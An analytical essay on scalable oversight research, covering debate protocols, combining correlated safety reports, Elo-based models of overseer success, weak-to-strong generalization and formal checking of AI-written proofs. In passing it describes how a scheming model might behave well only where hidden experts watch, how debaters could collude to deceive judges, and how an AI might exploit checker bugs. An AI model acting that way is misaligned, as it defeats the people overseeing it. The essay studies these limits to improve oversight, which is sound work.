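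Of course, the judge may have good reason to believe the shared assumption. Say the ten reports count in full if it is true and count for nothing if it is false, and that after reading them the judge is 90% sure of it. The probability that the system is safe is then

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.95

An eleventh report of the same kind would raise the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while evidence that made the judge 95% sure of the assumption would raise it to about 97%. The judge should therefore examine the assumption before reading more reports, but can do so only after noticing that the reports share it.

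Experiments with closed-form questions don't test this skill, because researchers score each verdict separately and the judge never has to combine them.

### Breaking the work into closed questions

A supporter of debate could reply that the judge has to assess only the small claim on which the debate ends, not the whole project, and that this claim may look much like an exam question. If so, experiments with closed-form questions test the part of the work that the judge would do.

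We can try this on the agent's paper about the alarm. Its reviewers' main concerns break down into questions like these:

| Question | What a judge needs to answer it |
| --- | --- |
| Did the six approaches fail in the agent's tests? | The code and time to run it |
| Does their failure show that no approach can work? | A short explanation of the fallacy |
| Had anyone already published the recommended method? | The earlier papers and help in reading them |
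| Were artificial changes to the data a fair test? | Experience of how real data change |
| Are the faults serious enough to reject the paper? | A view of how much each fault matters |

Debate could plausibly help a lay judge with the code, the fallacy and the earlier papers, and success on closed-form questions is some evidence that it would. It still takes judgement to decide whether the data were a fair test and how serious the faults are together.

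Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about safety assessments. One of their smaller questions is how relevant an experiment on a model organism is to judging whether a new system is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment. They accept that dividing the work is still useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole, but consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

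The fuzzy parts that need checking may also be hard to find. According to a comment on *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, the forum page of Jacob Pfau, one of the paper's authors, every part of the work involves judgement. An agent that writes a new program makes dozens of small choices, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, and a reviewer can't practically check them all.

The answers must then be combined. In the original form of debate, the parts make up a deductive argument, so a single false step defeats it. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities, and the example of the ten reports shows how much the combined result can depend on what the reports have in common. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily.

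Debate offers a partial remedy. An opponent who knows that ten papers share an assumption has an incentive to point it out, and the debaters can then argue about the assumption as a separate claim. This works only if someone knows about the connection. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some connections will be unknown, and that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two are correlated. For example, suppose two people each toss a coin and a third person records whether the coins match. Knowing one of these results doesn't help you guess another, but any two determine the third. A reviewer who compared papers only in pairs would miss this kind of connection.

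The AI reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' study were a milder case of the same difficulty, since they contained most of the right objections but barely indicated which ones mattered. Dividing up the work therefore addresses part of the criticism of closed-form questions, but a protocol that succeeds on such questions may still fail when somebody has to choose the questions or combine the answers.

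Researchers could separately test how well judges combine reports. They could give judges ten short reports on a question with a known answer, with some reports sharing a hidden assumption, and ask for a probability. Over many such cases, they could check whether judges were right nine times out of ten when they said 90%. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test for AI agents, using sets of correlated events.

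### Two kinds of substitute task

Most of the research that Bowkis and colleagues recommend requires fuzzy tasks for which somebody knows the truth. They suggest two sources.

#### Fuzzy work that experts can judge

Some fuzzy tasks are easy for an expert to supervise but hard for anyone else. Researchers can use these tasks instead of exam questions for sandwiching. Datasets in which experts have marked the errors in long solutions are a step towards this.

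However, experts disagree about fuzzy work, which makes the scores hard to interpret. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Lay judges with AI help who agreed with one committee 75% of the time would therefore be doing as well as another committee of experts. But if the conference accepts one paper in four, a judge who rejects every paper would also agree 75% of the time.

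Scott's π, the measure that corrects for chance agreement, distinguishes these cases. Two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers would agree by chance on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them, so for the committees

π = (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.33

A judge who rejects everything gets a π below zero. A study of this kind should compare lay judges' π scores with the level of agreement among experts, because even a very good judge won't get close to a π of 1.

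Expert review is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues say it took days and give this as one reason they could study only two papers. An oversight experiment would need many more papers, including some that deserved acceptance.

#### Completed research that the model has not seen

The other source is research that people finished after the model's training cutoff. Its outcome is known, but the people who did it had to make fuzzy judgements, such as which idea to pursue and when to give one up. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes and code from a half-finished project and comparing what it does next with what the researchers did. They also suggest having non-experts work on completed problems with agents' help, to see which ways of organising and reviewing the work lead to the right result.

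Shadow evaluations are close to this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay that accompanies Kirgis and colleagues' paper, credits the idea behind them to some of the co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute. These evaluations tested the agents and not the judges, but the same material could be used to test judges too. Researchers from another field could review the agents' papers, with or without a debate, and one could compare their reviews with those of the original authors.

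Results with automatic scores are easier to collect. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five published papers and removed the new method from each but kept the data and the scoring programs. Agents then had to invent a method that beat the earlier ones. An agent running on GPT-5 succeeded in 1 of 15 attempts. But a numerical score makes the task crisp again. Nobody has to decide whether the result is interesting or whether the experiments support the claims, which is where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed.

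It can also be hard to establish that a model hasn't seen the research. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a check in which models were given the titles of four safety papers and had to name their authors. For one paper, three of the models named four of the five authors. This doesn't prove that they had seen the paper, because many of its authors had also written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject, so the models may have guessed. Unpublished papers avoid the problem until they come out. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using weaker models with older training data, because more research has appeared since those models were trained.

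Published projects are also a biased sample, since researchers seldom publish the ideas they abandon. A judge who expected every project to succeed could do well on published work without any insight. To test whether a judge can recognise a dead end, researchers would have to include failed projects, but they may have little more than the team's opinion about why those projects failed.

### Whether developers use these protocols

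If leading AI developers already used debate or similar protocols in their ordinary work, their experience would be better evidence than any of these substitutes. Bodkin and colleagues state that no such use has been documented, but they don't describe a search for it, so the statement is best read as their view of the literature. The debate training experiments by Guan and Hou and by Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't contradict it, because both were research projects on questions with known answers. Developers may use such methods without publishing about them.

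The claim also depends on what counts as a scalable oversight protocol. Bodkin and colleagues themselves report that Anthropic relies partly on automatic reviews of AI-written code, with people stepping in only for exceptions. If AI help with reviewing is enough, this is a documented case. If the term covers only structured methods such as debate, the claim is plausible but unproven. Either way, there seem to be no published figures on whether a protocol that helps with exam questions also helps with real supervision.

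Bodkin and colleagues think the amount of work AI systems produce is a more immediate problem. They quote one OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and another who says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. In the open-source AI projects they studied, code output rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They propose audits in which the people responsible for a piece of work must explain it to independent auditors without AI help, and must stop developing it if they can't.

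A supervisor with a thousand changes to approve must first decide which ones to look at. Researchers could reproduce this problem in an experiment by giving judges far more solutions than they have time to read, putting serious errors in a few, and counting how many of those errors the judges miss.

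## Whether the lay–expert gap resembles the gap between humans and a superhuman AI

A lay judge in a GPQA debate, like a biologist judging a superhuman system's theory of a disease, could not have produced the answer and cannot check it directly. But both can question the system, look for contradictions, compare rival accounts and test a few small claims themselves.

A chemist's advantage over a lay person is largely knowledge that other people have and know how to teach. Teachers have spent generations finding ways to explain pH to beginners, and an honest debater can borrow their explanations. A superhuman system might reach a conclusion by a route that nobody has explained before. The system might still teach it well, since a new result is often much easier to follow than to discover. Conversation could then close part of the gap, but experiments on textbook chemistry can't show how much.

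The lay judge is also weaker than the expert in only one field. GPQA's non-experts were highly skilled and probably knew as much as the experts about how arguments work and how people dodge questions. Judges rely on these general skills when they don't know the subject. A superhuman system could be better than its judge at biology and also at persuasion, planning and predicting what the judge will notice.

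Experts make mistakes similar to ones the judge has seen other people make, such as a physicist dropping a sign or trusting a favourite theory too much, but AI systems may make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for.

All of this makes lay judges' work easier than the real problem, but many of them also don't know the field's basic vocabulary, which expert supervisors would. The biologist knows what a gene is, can run experiments, and could spend months on an important question.

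### Putting a number on the gap

Engels and colleagues measure the size of the gap with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict results. If the overseer has a rating of G and the system it oversees has a rating of H, the overseer's expected score is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

An overseer's expected score is 50% when the Elo ratings are equal, about 9% (1/11) when the overseer is 400 points behind, and about 1% (1/101) when the overseer is 800 points behind.

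Each AI model in the study has a general rating and separate ratings for how well it plays each role in an oversight game. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Engels and colleagues assume that skill in a role stays at a minimum until general ability reaches a certain level, then rises linearly with ability until it reaches a maximum.

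The researchers first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who starts can always win by saying 1 and then choosing each move so that it and the opponent's last move add up to five. Once a model has discovered this strategy, greater intelligence can't improve its play. The researchers had models write programs to play the game, and the results roughly followed the predicted shape, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

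The flat parts of the curve affect how the two gaps compare. Suppose, with invented ratings, that a lay judge has a general rating of 1,000, an expert judge and an expert-level system each have 1,400, and a superhuman system has 1,800, so both gaps are 400 points. Suppose also that skill at the game equals the general rating until it reaches a plateau.

| Where skill stops rising | Lay judge's chance against the expert-level system | Expert judge's chance against the superhuman system |
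| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 9% | 9% |
| At 1,400 for systems | 9% | 50% |
| At 1,200 for judges | 9% | 3% |

The lay judge has the same chance in all three cases, so an experiment with lay judges could not distinguish them. Irving and Askell's idea of a threshold also allows for lay judges to be on the lower plateau, below the level at which debate starts to help. If they are, their failure would be weak evidence about experts.

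Putting everyone on one scale is a simplification, because a lay judge and a chemist may be equally able in general and differ only in what they know about chemistry. The overseers and systems in this study differ in general ability, as people and a superhuman system would, so in that respect the study is closer to the real problem than most lay-judge experiments are.

### What the ratings show about debate

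Engels and colleagues tested debate with 13 models, using ratings from early 2025. One model argued both sides over three rounds and another judged. Judges with higher general ratings did better on three of the four question sets, but the debaters' general ratings made little difference. On the fourth set, BoolQ, neither rating mattered much. One would expect debaters' ratings to matter little if a stronger liar always faces an equally strong opponent. If the pattern continued above human level, people would find a superhuman debate no harder to judge than one between experts.

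There are good reasons not to extend the pattern that far. The general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, and the strongest model was well short of superhuman. Only 20 questions came from each question set. Engels and colleagues also point out that advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

The paper estimates the overseer's chance of success when the system is 400 general points ahead. The chance is 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games, which involve finding a liar in a group, detecting faults hidden in code and stopping an AI from escaping in a simulation. Debate looks much better only because a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. A judge who wins 51.7% of the time is barely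 better than one who guesses. These estimates are also extrapolations, since no two models in the study were 400 points apart.

The general scale may also stop working above human level, because Chatbot Arena's ratings depend on people recognising the better answer. If voters can't tell which of two superhuman systems is right, the ratings will measure which one they find more convincing.

### Many small steps

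People might avoid facing a large gap by overseeing a slightly stronger system and, once they trust it, having it oversee the next one, and so on. Cotra's case for sandwiching relied on such a small step beyond human ability, and Engels and colleagues calculate what happens when several steps follow one another.

Let D be the whole gap in general ability and n the number of equal steps. Let A be the overseer's advantage, meaning the number of points by which an overseer outplays a system of equal general ability. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, the chance that every step succeeds is

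P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400))]^n

The next table applies this formula to a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | No advantage (A = 0) | 400-point advantage (A = 400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% |

Small steps help only if the game favours the overseer. Otherwise, each one mainly adds another chance to fail. Even with a large advantage, too many steps reduce the chance of success, and the highest chance here is one in three. To have a 99% chance of succeeding at all four steps, the overseer would have to succeed 99.75% of the time at each one, which requires a lead of about 1,040 Elo points over the system it oversees. For comparison, Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year.

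The formula also treats the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on one another. A system that people wrongly trusted at step two would oversee step three, and it might let its own faults through.

Another weakness is that a win in the debate game requires one correct verdict, while supervising a new system would require thousands of them. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing games and numbers of steps than for forecasting whether people will keep control.

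### Small models as supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues created a large gap by replacing the human supervisor with a small model. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 to do a task, had it label new examples, and trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained GPT-4 on correct labels to find out how well it could do with good supervision.

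GPT-4 did better than its supervisor. On 22 language tasks it typically recovered about half of the performance gap, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions. Results were much worse for reward modelling, in which the model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The strong model recovered only about 30–40% of that gap, even with two improvements, one of which used the correct labels to decide when to stop training. Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to how developers supervise chatbots, so the poor result deserves more weight than its share of the experiments.

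Burns and colleagues describe several ways in which their set-up differs from people supervising a superhuman system, one being that a future model may easily imitate its supervisors. Suppose lay judges label 100 questions like the one about pH and get 70 right. If their 30 mistakes follow a pattern, such as trusting familiar names, a model that predicts lay answers can match all 100 labels, while a model that answers correctly matches only 70, so training favours imitation. If the mistakes were random, no model could predict them, and the correct answers would be the best guess at the labels.

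Future models will probably be very good at predicting human mistakes because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting a small model's mistakes, and larger student models were less likely to copy those mistakes. This may have made the results look too good. The researchers suggest checking this with human supervisors, for example by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models.

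The strong models' training data also probably included examples of people doing most of these tasks. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's training data contained questions similar to the simple science questions in SciQ, one of the question sets. The supervisor then only has to draw out what the model learned from such examples. A superhuman system's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text, which could make it harder to draw out.

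"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" includes one small experiment on whether a weak supervisor can draw out an ability that nobody demonstrated in training. AlexNet, an old image classifier, labelled pictures for newer models that had learned from images without labels. The newer models did much better than AlexNet. This suggests that a weak supervisor can draw out such an ability, at least when the task is to name what is in a picture, which people can easily check.

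Later papers confirm that training before the weak supervision matters a great deal. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of snapshots of language models taken during their initial training. Strong models began to outperform their weak supervisors only after enough of this training, and the change was fairly abrupt. This fits Burns and colleagues' worry, but it doesn't show whether the training helps by showing the model human answers or by giving it a general understanding that would extend to new problems.

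Other work focuses on the supervisor. The theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and the weak model's confidence needs to match its accuracy. Lay judges may struggle with this, since participants in Bowman and colleagues' MMLU experiment became overconfident when they had an assistant. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that people may have to supervise material that is unfamiliar as well as complex, which weakens their supervision further. In its method, the strong model learns how much weight to give each of several weak supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) excludes from training the weak labels that seem likely to do harm.

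Both methods may improve training, but neither makes a small model's mistakes more like a person's. Burns and colleagues' set-up lets researchers make the gap between supervisor and model as wide as they like, while lay-judge experiments have the right kind of supervisor, a person, but a narrower gap. Agreement between the two kinds of experiment would be better evidence than more experiments of either kind.

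### Testing on string theory

In response to Burns and colleagues' paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed testing oversight methods on the powerful models that people are worried about, which would avoid extrapolating from weak models to strong ones. The tests would use fields that closely resemble the real task and are about as hard, but in which somebody knows the truth.

His example of a real task is theoretical alignment research, where there may be no experts who can tell whether a powerful model's ideas are sound. An experiment could use string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, as a substitute. Overseers who don't know the field would try to get important results from the model without help from string theorists. The string theorists would then judge how well the overseers had done.

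This is sandwiching with a test that matches the real task much more closely. The overseers should be as unskilled at string theory as people are at the work they will have to supervise. A GPQA experiment doesn't try to match these skill levels and uses whatever gap exists between outsiders and experts. If the match is good, a method only has to carry over from one field to a similar one, not from weak models to strong ones or from small gaps to large ones.

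Matching the overseers would be difficult because nobody knows how far alignment researchers would be behind a model that is better at alignment than they are. Physicists from a neighbouring field might be a fairer match than people with no physics, because alignment researchers know the basic ideas of their own subject. Researchers could run the test with both groups to see how much the result depends on the choice. They would also need physics findings that aren't in the model's training data, because the model might otherwise repeat the literature.

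Greenblatt would use several such fields, developing a method on some and testing it on the others. If a method worked on four fields and failed on a fifth, researchers would learn that it doesn't work in every field, which they couldn't learn from more questions in the first four. He warns that reliable results require enough fields, and good ones may be hard to find.

He is more cautious about training a model on these fields than about using them to test a method. A model trained on string theory might learn to predict what people would conclude from the held-back evidence. It would then pass every test in which that evidence was sound, but could fail on the real task.

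Greenblatt doesn't expect the tests to work on a scheming model either. Such a model might guess which fields have hidden experts and behave well only in those. And once models are capable enough, there will be no similar fields with known answers left to test them on. He guesses that this becomes a serious problem with moderately superhuman systems, perhaps those more than three standard deviations smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. The proposal could therefore provide evidence well beyond what GPQA offers, but only on work that human experts can still grade.

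### Open mathematical problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems avoids that limit because a program can check the solutions. It had 50 entries after an expansion in July 2026.

One of them asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Nobody had constructed one of this size, but anyone who has such a grid can confirm that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in 334 places. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution by three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally credited it to AI. A person who knows no advanced mathematics could check that solution with a short program, even if the method of finding it was far beyond them.

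Such checks have limits, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution the programs could accept. Some programs provide only strong numerical evidence. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

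Most open problems require a proof of a general statement rather than an object, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Their benchmark has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it accepts only proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four AI systems tested solved none. A system may find a correct argument and still fail because it can't translate the argument into Lean, or because Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument relies on.

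OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, for example, had no such requirement. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the model attempted about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results did not have one.

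OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. The company said it found the problem in an internal audit, and it also revised 14 other manuscripts. A representative said about half the results had been released without full verification.

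Human referees could check the rest, but it would be slow. In the second round of First Proof, a test of AI systems on research problems, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Assigning two referees to each of OpenAI's manuscripts would require 1,444 reports.

### The size of the gap or the lack of a check

The Hadamard matrix and the withdrawn manuscripts suggest that the lack of a check is the more immediate obstacle. Mathematicians had failed to construct the matrix, yet checking it was trivial. The sign error was an ordinary human mistake that any specialist could presumably have understood once somebody pointed it out, but finding it required close reading.

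This evidence is one-sided, however, because people can only find errors they can recognise. If another manuscript contains a mistake too subtle for any mathematician to notice, it is still in the collection and looks like a correct proof. Without a formal check, the size of the gap determines which errors stay hidden.

The gap matters much less for correctness when a proof can be checked formally. Adamczewski and Bloom's checking program accepts a proof only if it proves exactly the agreed statement and uses no unapproved assumptions, so a system can't pass by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial. In terms of Engels and colleagues' model, the overseer has reached a point where a stronger opponent gains nothing. A superhuman system might still find a bug in the checker. Epoch AI decided not to use Lean in its own collection partly because AI systems might exploit obscure bugs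 in Lean.

Each kind of check also leaves some questions to people:

| Check | What it establishes | What people must still judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program that tests an object | The object passes the test | Whether the test is sound and the result matters |
| A formal proof | The formal statement is true, given the axioms | Whether the statement captures the problem, and whether the result is new or important |
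| Expert referees | The referees found no serious fault | Whether they missed one |

The wording of a formal statement can change the answer to a problem. In one Erdős problem, the word "density" has several possible meanings. An AI system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, while a third version remains open. Lean can confirm both results, but it can't determine which meaning Erdős intended.

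Judging importance takes expertise as well. Adamczewski and Bloom write that experts may need time to distinguish a significant new idea from a repackaging of earlier work. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports doubts about whether others can understand the AI-written proofs well enough to build on them. A supervisor who knows only that a theorem is true may be unable to tell what it implies. The gap in ability still matters for these judgements, even when the proof is known to be correct.

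A complete formal check may also take less time than expected. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. If that ratio were typical, developers could reasonably decline to have people review unformalised proofs. But most work that people will have to supervise, including safety assessments, has no formal checker equivalent to Lean.

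The unformalised manuscripts could be used in an oversight experiment. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company will add more Lean versions as they become available. Researchers could ask mathematicians to judge the remaining manuscripts now, some with the help of a debate, and compare their verdicts with the formal results later. Any mistakes would be the model's own, and no expert would know the answers in advance.

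Correct proofs would tend to get their labels before wrong ones, though. Researchers could label a proof correct once somebody formalised it, but a failed attempt would not show that the proof was wrong, because Lean's library might only lack a standard result. To label a manuscript wrong, they would have to wait until someone found the error or disproved the claimed theorem. Until then, only correct proofs would have labels, so a mathematician who accepted every manuscript would appear to be an excellent judge.
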